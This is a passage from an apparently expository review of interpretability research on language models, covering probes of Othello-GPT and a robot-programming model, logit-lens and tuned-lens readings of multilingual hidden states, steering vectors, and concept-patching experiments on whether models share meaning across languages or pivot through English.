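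The probes predicted the robot's direction, its distance from the starting point and whether it faced an obstacle, after each instruction that the model wrote. In the second half of training, their accuracy rose closely in step with the share of correct programs. But the hidden states might have contained only the starting grids and a list of the instructions so far, with the probe tracing the robot's path. Jin and Rinard therefore kept the programs and hidden states as they were, gave the instructions new meanings, recomputed where the robot would go, and trained new probes to predict that. If the hidden states were only a list, the new probes should do as well as the old ones. In one version, left and right changed places. In the other, every instruction got a different meaning, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward and "move" turned it left. The accuracies for the robot's current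 state, in percent, were:

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every new probe did worse, so the hidden states fit the real meanings better than the altered ones. How much better is harder to judge. Changing all the meanings gives the larger drop, but it also makes the path harder to follow, because four of the five instructions then turn the robot, up from two. Swapping left and right is the fairer comparison because it barely changes the difficulty. But the mirrored path is easy to derive from the real one, so even a model that represented the real path perfectly would show only a small drop. The two-layer probe lost only 1.7 points in this comparison. A stronger probe can evidently do much of the tracing itself,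 so a high score from one is weaker evidence that the hidden states contain the meanings.

Jin and Rinard changed the labels and not the hidden states, although they call their method an intervention. Their result therefore shows that the model carries information about the robot's state in a form that is easy to extract, but it doesn't show that the model uses this information to choose the next instruction.

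### One board or many local rules

The main objection to the Othello result is that the board may be the combined effect of many narrow rules. A programmer would write one capturing rule for every square and direction. A network could instead have a separate rule for each pattern. For example, one rule might be that if the opponent has just played A4, B4 was mine and C4 was theirs, then B4 is now theirs. Enough of these rules would give the right board in nearly every game, and a probe could read it, even though nothing in the network would correspond to the general rule.

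Researchers who analysed Othello-GPT in 2024 found that many independent rules, each confined to a small part of the board, contributed to the network's record of the board. Successive layers often strengthened and weakened the same part of that record. The researchers' best guess was that the network had learnt only a collection of such rules, but they couldn't rule out that it had also learnt a single compact procedure.

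Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that from about the thirtieth move, the network often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game most of the empty squares are legal moves anyway, so simpler cues may be enough. But the board still mattered at that stage, since editing it changed the predicted moves correctly, with an average of 0.11 errors. The network seems to use both the board and the simpler cues.

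One reply is that a transformer has no loop that could update the board after each move. As Nanda and colleagues point out, doing this would take a layer for every move, and the network has eight layers for up to 60 moves. It has to work out the squares largely in parallel, and copying the capturing rule for different parts of the board may be about the best it can do. If the copies differ only in their coordinates, together they amount to the general rule written out in full and still have a short description. If each copy has its own gaps, the network should fail in unusual games. Its error rate of 0.01% suggests that gaps rarely matter in random games, but the network trained on the same kind of game.

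The edits don't settle this, even on the unreachable boards, because they test how the network gets from a board to its legal moves, while the local rules concern how it gets from the list of moves to a board. For the same reason, the local rules don't undermine the edits. A board assembled from fragments can still meet all three of Harding's requirements. But the objection does weaken the expectation that the board will stay accurate in unfamiliar conditions. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) thinks this kind of fragmentation is common in neural networks and describes their competence as often spread over "locally reliable fragments".

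Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, re-examined the result without relying on probes. They trained seven models on Othello games, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2 and Mistral, and looked for a linear map W that turns one model's hidden states F₁ into another's, F₂, for the same games:

W* = argmin ‖W F₁ − F₂‖.

After this mapping, the hidden states of different models were similar, with scores between about 69% and 97% depending on the pair and the data, even when the procedure that found the map had no information about which states came from the same point in a game. The embedding closest to that of a predicted square also tended to belong to a neighbouring square. Yuan and Søgaard regard these results as considerably stronger evidence than the earlier probes that the models had learnt a representation of the board.

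It's hard to agree with them. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games their top move was illegal more than a quarter of the time, so they are very unlikely to have shared an accurate representation of the board. Models would also have similar hidden states if they had learnt the same local rules or recorded little more than which squares were full. The comparison does show that what Othello-GPT learnt was not specific to one architecture. The edits remain better evidence that a network represents and uses the board.

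Yuan and Søgaard also had their models produce two moves in a row. With the full set of random games, the error rate rose from below 0.1% for one move to about 3–6% for two. A network that reliably updated an accurate board should produce the second move about as accurately as the first, so this result fits the local rules better than a general rule.

### One notation at a time

All these experiments used small models and tiny worlds, in which a program can compute the correct situation at every step. This is rarely possible for ordinary text. No program can list everything that is true at the end of a novel, so researchers could only probe for a few selected facts. The experiments also don't show whether today's much larger models track situations in the same way outside games.

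These experiments test language independence even less directly. BART and T5 were given the beaker texts in English, Othello-GPT was trained on one set of names for the squares, and Jin and Rinard's model was trained on one programming language. Representations like these are evidence against the view that models only store input-output pairs, but a model that has them could still use separate machinery for each language, convert other languages into English internally, or use a code shared by all of them. An Othello board is the same whatever its squares are called, but a network trained on two sets of names could learn two unrelated representations of it. An obvious test for a shared code in the box stories would be to train a probe for the coin on English texts alone and then apply it, unchanged, to the hidden states for *La moneta va nella scatola 3* ("The coin goes into box 3").

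## Comparing the hidden states of different languages

In 2016, engineers at Google reported signs of an interlingua that nobody had designed. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a single network for several languages, in which a marker at the start of each input gives the target language. The network could translate Portuguese into Spanish without any training examples for that pair, which is called zero-shot translation. The better of two versions scored 24.75 BLEU, compared with 30.91 for translating into English first and 31.50 for a network trained directly on Portuguese and Spanish. Spanish into Japanese was harder, with scores of 9.14 for zero-shot translation and 18.00 for translating through English.

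The evidence for an interlingua was a map of the network's internal vectors. The engineers took 74 sentences, each in English, Japanese and Korean, and used another version of the network to translate them from each language into the other two. They recorded the 9,978 vectors that carried information from the part that processes the source sentence to the part that produces the translation, and reduced them to three dimensions with a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. Vectors for the same sentence generally formed one cluster, regardless of language. The cluster for a sentence about the height of the stratosphere, for example, contained vectors from all three source languages.

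In a simpler network, trained only from Portuguese into English and from English into Spanish, many zero-shot translations lay in a region of their own. The further a zero-shot translation lay from a trained translation of the same sentence, the lower its BLEU score tended to be, with a correlation of −0.42. The network therefore seems to have used a shared representation for only some sentences. *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation* (2018) reports significantly better zero-shot translation from a network designed with a shared component, which also suggests that the sharing that arose without one was incomplete.

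### Translations compared with unrelated sentences

Flattening thousands of dimensions into three can distort distances, so later studies usually compare the full vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A high value means little by itself, because a model's hidden states can resemble one another whatever the text. If an English sentence has a similarity of 0.85 with its Chinese translation and 0.80 with a random Chinese sentence, only the difference of 0.05 can be due to what the sentence says.

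Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, used 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations. They ran each sentence through a model and saved the hidden state at the last token. For each layer ℓ they then computed

Δ_ℓ = mean cos(h_ℓ(English), h_ℓ(its translation)) − mean cos(h_ℓ(English), h_ℓ(another Chinese sentence)).

The models were Llama-2 and Llama-3, trained mostly on English; Baichuan-2, trained mostly on Chinese; and BLOOM, trained on a more balanced mix of languages. In all of them, even BLOOM, the hidden states of translations were more alike than those of unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. Wu and colleagues call the shared space a semantic hub, after a theory that one region of the human brain combines meaning from sight, sound and language.

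A random sentence is a weak baseline because it usually has a different topic, so a hidden state that recorded only the topic would pass the test. Wu and colleagues ran a stricter test on English and a formal notation that spells out who did what to whom. They compared sentences like "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with the correct notation and with a version that swapped Eleanor and Evelyn. Across 2,233 sentences, the hidden state for the correct version was closer to the one for the English sentence, although one model, BLOOM, did little better than chance. Their comparison of English with Chinese has no such control, so it is weaker evidence that the shared part of the hidden states records more than the topic.

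The hidden state for "5+3" was also closer to the one for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with a different value. For sums, this shows less than it seems to, because equal sums of two numbers also have equal averages, so a model that merely blended the sizes of the numbers could produce the same result.

### Reading the middle layers as words

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, shows which words a hidden state resembles. It applies the unembedding, which normally follows the last layer, to the state from an earlier one:

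p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ)).

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, norm is the rescaling the network applies before unembedding, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The result is the next-token prediction the model would make if its remaining layers left h_ℓ unchanged.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues applied this method to Llama-2 in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024). One of their prompts lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives *fleur* and stops where the Chinese should begin. At the final layer, the most probable token is 花, the correct translation. In the middle layers, it is "flower", although the prompt contains no English.

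Almost 90% of Llama-2's training text was English, and 0.13% was Chinese. Wendler and colleagues chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, to make the languages easy to tell apart. They also used 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. The model had to translate a word, repeat it, or fill a gap in a sentence. At each layer, the researchers compared the probabilities of the correct word in the target language and its English equivalent.

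The largest Llama-2 has 80 layers. When it translated into Chinese, the readings from the first 40 layers were close to random, with an entropy of about 14 bits out of a maximum of 15 for its 32,000 tokens. From layer 41 to layer 70, the entropy was only 1–2 bits, and the English word was more probable than the Chinese one. The Chinese word became more probable in the last ten layers. The two smaller Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B, from another developer, showed much the same pattern. The main exception was the task of repeating a Chinese word, in which the Chinese and English probabilities rose together.

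Ordinary text gives similar results. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia, each cut off before some word, and compared that word with its English translation. In Llama-3 the English word was more probable from about layer 17 to layer 31. When Baichuan-2 processed English text, its middle layers were closer to Chinese. The pivot language, if there is one, is therefore the main language of the training text, which need not be English. In BLOOM no language clearly dominated, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning.

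### Code, sums and pictures

The same study also applied both measurements to code and images. After a comma in a Python list, Llama-2's middle layers favoured the English word "and" over the code that came next, on average over 6,923 commas. LLaVA, which accepts images as well as text, divides a picture into patches and gives each patch its own hidden states. For plain red, green, blue and black pictures, the token nearest to a patch's hidden state was the name of its colour more than 20% of the time in some middle layers, far above chance for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

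Wu and colleagues then altered the hidden states to see whether the output changed. While Llama-3 was continuing Spanish or Chinese text, they added the difference between the states for "Good" and "Bad" to change the text's mood. The English pair worked about as well as a pair from the text's own language. Adding the difference between the English words "start" and "end" made Llama-2 write a Python function call with two arguments instead of one in up to 67% of 159 cases. In pictures with two colours, they could make a model name a third colour by replacing the states for one of the two with the third colour's English name.

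In their most striking example, they added the difference between the vectors for "two" and "three" when the model had reached "4=1+". The model then wrote "2" instead of "3" and completed the sum as "4=1+2+1". It did the equivalent in more than 90% of 846 sums at the best setting. They take the extra "+1" as a sign that the change affected the model's reasoning. But the model could have added 1 because the text it had already written, "4=1+2", was 1 short, however the "2" got there. The result does show that a direction derived from English words can change which digit the model writes.

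### Which words pass through English

Wendler and colleagues studied single words, mostly nouns. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of every word appeared in the logit lens readings. For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Gemma's developers trained it mainly on English, while Aya's training covered 23 languages.

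Content words such as nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did in Llama and Aya. When Llama continued a French sentence about a boat, *eau* ("water"), *lac* ("lake") and *soleil* ("sun") appeared in English first, but *du* and *le* did not. Part of this difference may come from the method, since *du* corresponds to the two words "of the" in English, so there is no single equivalent to look for. But it would also make sense for a model to choose content in a representation shared across languages and handle grammar with processing specific to French.

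Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics with vectors from different languages. For a pair such as "love" and "hate", the steering vector v is the difference between their hidden states, and the researchers changed the state at a given layer by

h ← h + γv,

where γ sets the strength. A second vector pushed the model towards the desired output language. They counted an attempt as a success if the sentence contained the target word and didn't collapse into nonsense. English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language in which the model was writing. Schut and colleagues argue that a truly universal space would make vectors from all languages work equally well.

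That doesn't follow, because English vectors may simply be less noisy. The models were trained on far more English and split English words into fewer tokens. Mixtral uses an average of 1.3 tokens for each test word in English and 3.5 in Mandarin, so it has to combine a Mandarin word's meaning from several positions. Even if the space favoured no language, the difference between two well-formed English states could work better. In the sentiment experiment by Wu and colleagues, English worked only about as well as the text's own language.

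Another experiment by Schut and colleagues points towards shared content. They blended the hidden states for a question about a capital city in two languages, for example

α h(Dutch question) + (1 − α) h(English question).

Changing α mainly changed the language of the answer, while the model's accuracy stayed roughly between its accuracies in the two languages. We would expect this if each state were the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for Dutch or English. But the models leaned towards answering in English, which Schut and colleagues count as evidence for an English-centred space.

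### English, or a code whose nearest words are English

The researchers largely agree on the results but interpret them differently. Schut and colleagues conclude that models choose content words in a space centred on English. Wendler and colleagues argue that the middle layers contain "concepts biased toward English", so the models pivot through English categories rather than English words.

A small example shows how a state with nothing English in it can still decode to an English word. Let c be a direction for the idea of a flower, e a direction for English and z one for Chinese, all perpendicular and of length 1. Suppose the rows of the unembedding matrix are

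- "flower": 0.5c + e
- 花: 0.3c + z

If the hidden state is 20c, it contains only the idea, but "flower" scores 10 and 花 scores 6. The logit lens therefore makes "flower" about 55 times as probable, since exp(4) ≈ 55. If later layers add 10z, the score for 花 rises to 16, above the 10 for "flower". The top word changes from English to Chinese, although the model has translated nothing from English. This only requires the English word to have a larger share of the common direction, which is plausible after training mostly on English.

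Wendler and colleagues support their view with a measure they call token energy, which compares a hidden state with the rows u of the unembedding matrix:

E² = (mean of cos²(h, u_t) over all tokens t) / (mean of cos²(u_s, u_t) over all pairs of tokens).

A typical token would have a token energy (E) of about 1. In the largest Llama-2, E stayed near 0.2 until layer 70, so most of the state lay in directions that hardly affect the word scores. The model could use those directions to represent context, the target language, or aspects of the concept that no single word captures. However, E rose only to about 0.3 in the last ten layers, when the model was about to write a Chinese word. Low token energy therefore shows that the middle states contain much more than an English word, but not that the rest is independent of English.

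BLOOM is better evidence for a representation shared across languages. A text and its translation had similar hidden states in the model's middle layers, even though the logit lens showed no pivot language there. Baichuan-2's lean towards Chinese is also consistent with a shared representation that is closest to whichever language dominated training. Such a representation seems more likely than literal translation into English, at least for common nouns and verbs.

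For their main tests, Wendler and colleagues used only words with one-token English translations. For most of these words, both hypotheses predict the same readings, so the tests can't show which hypothesis is correct. Words that mark a distinction English lacks, such as *tu* and *vous*, would be much more informative.

### Three probes of the same states

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, asked whether different ways of identifying the language of a hidden state give the same answer. They tested up to 12 models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion weights, and 27 languages. Their probes were:

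- The ordinary logit lens.
- The tuned lens, which first puts the state through a small trained map for that layer. Training makes the result as close as possible to what the model's final layer would give.
- A Gaussian mixture model, which ignores words and asks which language's hidden states are nearby. For every layer, the researchers described the states of each language by an average μ and a spread Σ, using up to 100 texts per language. They then calculated q(language k | h) = N(h; μ_k, Σ_k) / Σ_j N(h; μ_j, Σ_j), where N is the bell-shaped normal density and the sum runs over all candidate languages.

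The first tasks were like those of Wendler and colleagues, where the right word is known in every language. In translations that didn't involve English, the English word was a strong competitor in the middle and later layers of Llama-2, a weaker one in Aya-23, and weaker still in Apertus, whose training was highly multilingual. The English readings from Llama-2 were therefore reproducible, but they don't describe multilingual models in general.

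To study open-ended text, Bayazit and colleagues used 882 questions in ten non-English languages. They used the two lenses to generate a short continuation from a middle layer, and a separate program identified its language. For the same hidden states, the ordinary logit lens gave much more probability to English, while the tuned lens and the mixture model favoured the language of the question. The gap between the logit lens and the mixture model was widest for moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1, particularly in the third quarter of the layers.

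The mixture model's results also differed between language models. In Llama-2 and Aya-23, its language assignments became less certain in early layers and more certain again in later ones, as if the languages mixed and then separated. Aya's states looked English for some layers in between. When Apertus's states didn't match the language of the question, they almost always matched a language other than English. In OLMo-2, an English-centred model, the languages stayed separate through nearly all layers, according to the mixture model.

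The developers of OLMo-2 and Apertus have published versions from different stages of training, so Bayazit and colleagues could follow both models from about 210 billion to 4 trillion tokens of text. The mixture model and the logit lens rarely gave the same language at any stage. Neither the subject of the questions nor further training to follow instructions made much difference to the readings.

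The paper concludes that the probes measure different aspects of multilingual processing, so any claim about a model's internal language depends on which probe is used. Nobody knows the true language of a hidden state, if it has one, so the comparison can't show which probe is right. The study also included no interventions. Still, its results are a good reason not to rely on the logit lens alone to identify the language in which a model thinks.

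### What each probe can mistake for a language

The logit lens favours English partly because it scores one token at a time, and English words are more often single tokens. Llama-3.1 splits the test words of Schut and colleagues into an average of 1.4 tokens in English and 2.1 in German, so a German word may appear only as a fragment that could begin many words. Wendler and colleagues suspected the same effect in their repetition task, where the detour through English was least pronounced for Chinese, the language whose test words were all single tokens. The lens also expresses every state as probabilities over words, so it cannot show that a state belongs to no language.

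The tuned lens is biased toward the language of the final prediction because it learns to turn a middle state into that prediction. If the prediction is Chinese, training rewards the lens for turning an English-like state into a Chinese word. If the lens produces words in the language of the task, that is therefore poor evidence against a detour through English. Wendler and colleagues decided against using it for this reason.

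The mixture model depends on the texts that define each language. French and Hindi texts differ in script, in tokens per word and perhaps in subject. Hidden states that retain any of these differences will be identifiable as French or Hindi even if the language model represents meaning in a shared code. Bayazit and colleagues found similar curves across subjects and after adding six languages chosen for overlaps in script or family, which makes subject an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out script or tokenisation. Hindi would be a useful test case because it is closely related to Urdu, which has a different script, and shares its own script with Marathi. If the mixture model confused Hindi with Marathi more than with Urdu, it would probably be responding to script.

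A hidden state also may not belong to just one language. If languages share only part of a state, a probe could identify a state as French even though it is similar to the states for translations of the same text. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied directions that distinguish pairs of eight European languages in the space where a model scores words. After they rescaled the space to correct for correlations between its dimensions, the directions for pairs with no language in common were mostly close to perpendicular, and the remaining overlap tended to follow family resemblances among the languages. Adding a language's direction to a state shifted the scores of individual words but gave only limited control over the text the model wrote.

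### Why the states have to be changed

Measuring how similar hidden states are, or decoding them into words, does not show how later layers use them. Two translations might have similar states because both states encode the topic, while the model takes the exact meaning from another part of the state that differs between languages. Decoding the middle layers would give "flower" whether the model needs that word to reach 花 or the word happens to lie near the concept the model uses.

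The steering experiments give stronger evidence because they change the output. However, steering strongly towards "good" can make a Spanish text more cheerful without showing how the model represents a particular Spanish sentence. Concept patching is a closer test. The investigator takes the hidden state for one word from a translation between two languages and inserts it into a translation between two others. Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues did this with Llama-2 in *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* If the model then writes the patched word correctly in the new target language, its later layers must be able to use content from a different pair of languages.

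## Moving a concept from one language's computation into another's

Concept patching tests whether the part of a network that produces French can use content that the network took from Spanish or Polish. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, illustrate the method with a mill and a skirt:

1. The investigator writes several source prompts. Each one lists five words with their translations, then gives the word for "mill" and stops where its translation should begin. One prompt goes from Spanish to English and ends with *molino*, and another goes from Polish to Russian.
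2. The model reads each prompt, and the investigator saves the hidden state at the last token of the word for "mill", at a chosen layer j and at every later layer.
3. The investigator averages the saved states, layer by layer.
4. The model then reads a target prompt that asks for the French translation of the Estonian word *seelik* ("skirt"). At the last token of *seelik*, the investigator replaces the hidden states with the averages and lets the model continue.

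With k source prompts s₁, …, s_k, the replacement is

h_ℓ(target) ← (1/k) Σ_i h_ℓ(s_i) for every layer ℓ ≥ j.

Without the patch, a correct answer would be *jupe*. The patch succeeds if the model instead writes *moulin*, French for "mill". The target prompt doesn't mention a mill and the source prompts contain no French, so the concept must come from the inserted states and the choice of French from the target prompt.

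### What a success rules out

If the model had a separate code for each language, the components that translate Estonian into French would need a state in the Estonian code and could not use a blend of Spanish and Polish codes. The model would produce nonsense, or perhaps *jupe* if enough information about the skirt remained elsewhere in the prompt.

A patch from a single source prompt would be weaker evidence. The model might have separate machinery for each pair of languages, like the direct translation programs of the 1950s, and a state in the Spanish code might set off the Spanish-French part. The averaging is there to test this. If a hidden state is the sum of a part for the concept, z_C, and a part for the language, z_i, the average is

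z_C + (1/k) Σ_i z_i,

which keeps the concept at full strength and blurs only the language. If the codes are unrelated, the average contains only a weakened copy of each.

However, weakened copies could still be enough. Suppose five source languages go into the average, and the model has a separate component for translating each of them into French. Each component would receive its own code at a fifth of the usual strength and raise the score of *moulin* by a fifth of the usual amount, so together they would raise it by the full amount. This would require all five components to be active even though the prompt gives Estonian as the input language. It also fits poorly with the finding that translations have similar hidden states. Separate components are therefore an unlikely explanation of a success, but averaging alone doesn't rule them out.

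The English pivot explanation is harder to rule out. If the Spanish and Polish states both contain something close to the English word "mill", their average does too. The shared content could also be little more than an entry number in a multilingual dictionary, which would let the model produce *moulin* without representing anything about mills.

### A book, a lemon and five pairs of languages

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, a later version of their paper on Llama-2, began with a simpler patch. In one run the model translated "book" from German to Italian, and in the other it translated "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the very end of the first prompt, where the answer is about to begin, into the same place in the second run, one layer at a time. The smallest Llama-2, which has 32 layers, then gave these answers:

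- Up to layer 11, it still wrote the Chinese for "lemon".
- From layer 12 to about layer 16, it wrote *limone*, the Italian for "lemon".
- In later layers, it wrote *libro*, the Italian for "book".

In the middle range of layers, the patch changed the output language but not the concept. The state at the end of the prompt therefore contains the output language by layer 12, but information about the word to translate doesn't arrive from an earlier position until around layer 16.

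They then patched the position of the word itself, as in the example of the mill. Inserting a state for "book" from the German-Italian run made the model write the Chinese for "book". When they averaged the states from five prompts with different language pairs, the probability of the right Chinese word went up. Averaging the states from several prompts with the same pair did not raise it, so the gain came from mixing languages. They found the same improvement in five other models, including the largest Llama-2 and the more multilingual Aya 23.

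Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so a fifth of the average came from a Chinese word. This flaw in the design can't explain why the German-Italian state worked by itself, but it makes the averaged result somewhat less impressive.

Dumas and colleagues also tested whether the model could use the averaged state to define a word as well as translate it. They wrote prompts that list words with their definitions, inserted the averaged state at the last word, and let the model write the definition. A program then scored how close the result was to dictionary definitions. Definitions from averaged states scored about as well as those the model wrote when given the word itself, or slightly better. States taken from translation prompts worked about as well as states taken from definition prompts. A definition that is on topic but wrong in detail could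 still score well. Still, if the averaged state held only a dictionary number for the word, the model could not write a definition unless later layers could use that number to look up the meaning.

### How early in training the sharing appears

A model might begin with a separate code for each language and merge them gradually. Körner and colleagues looked for this in 26 versions of EuroLLM-1.7B saved during training. The model is fairly small and was trained mainly on European languages. They took human translations of 398 concepts, all nouns, and formed 256 pairs, each with one concept to insert and one to replace. The two concepts in a pair shared no words in any of the languages.

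Their main test was stricter than the illustration with the mill. The source prompts did not use English or any language in the target prompt. For a French-to-English target prompt, they averaged over all 42 ordered pairs of seven other languages. They also required the model to write the whole word correctly, because "organ" and "organizer" can share a first token. The answers were in English, Russian or Chinese.

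For most language pairs, and from early in training, the patched model produced the inserted concept at least about as often as the unpatched model translated the same word. This was easy to achieve at the start, because the model tended to copy words instead of translating them. But there was no long period in which the model could translate while patching between languages failed. Such a period would be expected if separate codes for each language had gradually merged. The first saved version had already trained on roughly 48 billion tokens, about 1% of the total, so the languages may still have had separate codes before then.

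Patching also helped more when the model had trained on more text in the answer's language. It helped most in English, which made up half of the text in the first 90% of training, less in Chinese (3–4%), and least in Russian (2–3%). Differences in grammar may explain part of the gap between Chinese and Russian, since more of the wrong Russian answers were wrong only in grammatical form. The input language of the target prompt made much less difference, as one would expect if the patch replaces most of what the model took from the input word.

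In the last tenth of training, the developers added texts aligned across many languages instead of mainly with English, and translation improved, especially for languages with less training text. Körner and colleagues think the new texts helped to align these languages. But the developers also raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34.4% at the same time, so the aligned texts may not explain all of the improvement.

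Körner and colleagues also took states from prompts in which the model only had to copy an English word. If the model translated by way of English words, as the pivot hypothesis holds, these states should work best. They did at first when the answer was in English, but for answers in Chinese or Russian, they worked no better than the average over other languages and sometimes worse. The comparison is not quite fair, because the average draws on at least 30 language pairs and should contain less noise. In OLMo-2, which was trained on English text that included other languages only by accident, the English states usually worked better. The role of English therefore seems to depend on how much of the training text is in other languages.

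### Avocados and attorneys

Translations from an averaged state sometimes scored higher than the model's own. Körner and colleagues had native speakers examine the answers and found that the improvement often had a more ordinary explanation than the shared representation being clearer than that of any one word. For example, French *avocat* means both "attorney" and "avocado". The unpatched model chose "avocado", which counted as an error because the word list expected "attorney", the patched model's answer.

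The patched model had an easier task because the inserted state already indicated which meaning was intended, while the unpatched model had only a word that could mean either a lawyer or a fruit. Most of the other languages in the average have separate words for the two. Patching also stopped the model from copying words that look the same in both languages. For example, the patched model correctly translated French *tour* as "tower", which the unpatched model had left as "tour". Both effects raise the score, but they don't show that the model has become better at translating. They may also explain some of the improvement that Dumas and colleagues found.

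The results are still good evidence of sharing, because the sense that remained after averaging was the one the languages had in common. The wrong answers also support this. Many were gibberish in the first stages of training, but after that they were more often partly right than completely wrong. The model might write "dress" for "skirt", "drink" for "liquor" or "arrow" for "archer". An inserted state can evidently contain the approximate meaning even when the model fails to find the exact word.

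### When the model settles word order, language and content

Two studies from 2026 applied patching to longer texts to find out in which layers different aspects of the output are settled. *Separating Syntax from Language* uses the fact that French usually puts the adjective after the noun, while Dutch puts it before. One prompt asks for a French translation of "I saw the green car" and breaks off after *J'ai vu la*, so the next word should be *voiture* ("car"). Another asks for a Dutch translation of "I saw the red chair" and breaks off just before *rode* ("red"). When the researchers copied the final state from the Dutch run into the French one, the word Llama 3 8B favoured depended on the layer. From layer 14 it was *verte* ("green" in French), so only the word order had changed. From layer 17 it was *groene* ("green" in Dutch), and from layer 19 it was *rode*.

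Word order, language and content appeared in the same sequence in eight of nine combinations of model and sentence type. However, the separate effect on word order was small, raising the probability of the relevant words by at most 10 percentage points on average, and by almost nothing in mGPT, a model trained on a balanced mix of languages.

The paper's logit lens results are more useful for the dispute about English. When Llama 3 was about to write *pomme rouge* in French, its middle layers favoured the English noun "apple", but before the German equivalent, which starts with the adjective, they favoured "red". A model that first composed an English phrase and then translated it would have "red" first in both cases. So the middle layers do not follow English word order, even if their words are close to English. In mGPT, the logit lens showed no sign of English.

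Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, worked with whole sentences. They chose texts that a model translates well in one direction, such as from Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as from Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the model's internal state at the end of the prompt for the good translation into the run that produced the bad one. To separate the effect of the sentence's content from other effects, they repeated this with the state from an unrelated sentence and with the average state over many sentences.

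In Gemma 3 4B, all of these patches had almost the same effect at layer 16, switching the model to English. The state from the right sentence worked no better than one from an unrelated sentence, so at this layer it supplied a general signal for English. One layer later, the right sentence began to produce better translations than an unrelated one. When the two directions differed in a target language other than English, the patch mostly took effect only around layers 22 to 24, and often not at all. Between Ukrainian and Russian, it changed the language of at most 8% of the outputs.

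They found the same jump in a four-option reading comprehension test. When they patched in the state from a language in which the model answered correctly, its accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while states from other questions left it near chance. The patched state may contain the letter of the right option, which is the same in every language, so this result is weaker evidence about meaning than it seems.

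The layers at which patches first had a clear effect were:

| Study | Model | Order of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Dumas and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | language (12), concept (16) |
| *Separating Syntax from Language* | Llama 3 8B, French and Dutch | word order (14), language (17), content (19) |
| Qian and Scherrer | Gemma 3 4B | English (16), content (17), other target language (24) |
| Qian and Scherrer | Qwen3.5 9B | English (18), content (19), other target language (28) |
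| Qian and Scherrer | Llama 3.1 8B | English (13), content (14), other target language (24) |

The studies differ on when a model settles on a language other than English. In the first two, it does so before settling on the content, while in Qian and Scherrer's it does so well after. This may be because the first two examined only the next word, whereas Qian and Scherrer changed a single state in the prompt and then let the model write a whole translation. As it wrote, the model could still use the unaltered name of the target language and switch back to that language. The order may also depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention work on recalling facts in which the model settled on the concept before the language. In all the studies, language and content can change separately, at least in part.

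### The right concept without the word for it

A model that fails in a language with little training text may lack the concept, or may have it but be unable to express it in that language. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these cases in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*. They had Aya-23 and Llama 3.1, each with about 8 billion weights, translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages (108 language pairs). They used the logit lens to read the later layers, excluding the last, and counted a concept as found if any of these layers gave a correct word for it in any language other than the source.

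Averaged over all combinations, Llama's final answer was right for 35% of the words. In about 59% of its failures, an earlier layer had given a correct word in some other language. Out of 100 words, Llama would thus translate about 35 correctly, reach the right concept but fail to express it for another 39, and never reach it for the remaining 26. In translation from Spanish to Marathi, 91% of failures occurred after the model had reached the right concept. Most failures were of this kind in 78% of the combinations for Llama and 65% for Aya. When the input language was weak, the failure tended to come earlier. For example, Aya rarely reached the right concept from Telugu, even when translating into French.

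The method counts a concept as found if it appears even once, in any of several layers and dozens of languages, so some matches may be accidental. Bafna and colleagues also did not alter any states, so they did not show that the model would have used the concept they found. The two stages are not fully independent, since the share of concepts found in Aya was 33 percentage points lower when it translated from Spanish into Amharic than into English.

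Still, the result fits the patching experiments, in which success depended strongly on the output language. It is also a reason for caution about tests that look only at a model's answers, because a wrong answer in Marathi doesn't show that the model represents Marathi and Spanish separately. The model could reach the same concept from both languages and fail only when putting it into Marathi. In a small test with four language pairs, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 found about as many concepts as the smaller version but expressed more of them.

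### Beyond single nouns

Dumas et al. and Körner et al. patched single nouns, nearly all of which have close equivalents in the languages they used. Dumas et al. point out that they did not test words such as German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods. No one patched the difference between *tu* and *vous* either, which would be a better test of the English pivot. Moving "mill" from one prompt to another also doesn't show how a model represents who called whom in "Louise called Abdel". Studying such relations requires other interventions. Anthropic's experiments on the J-space, a small set of internal directions tied to words, test some uses of content beyond translation.

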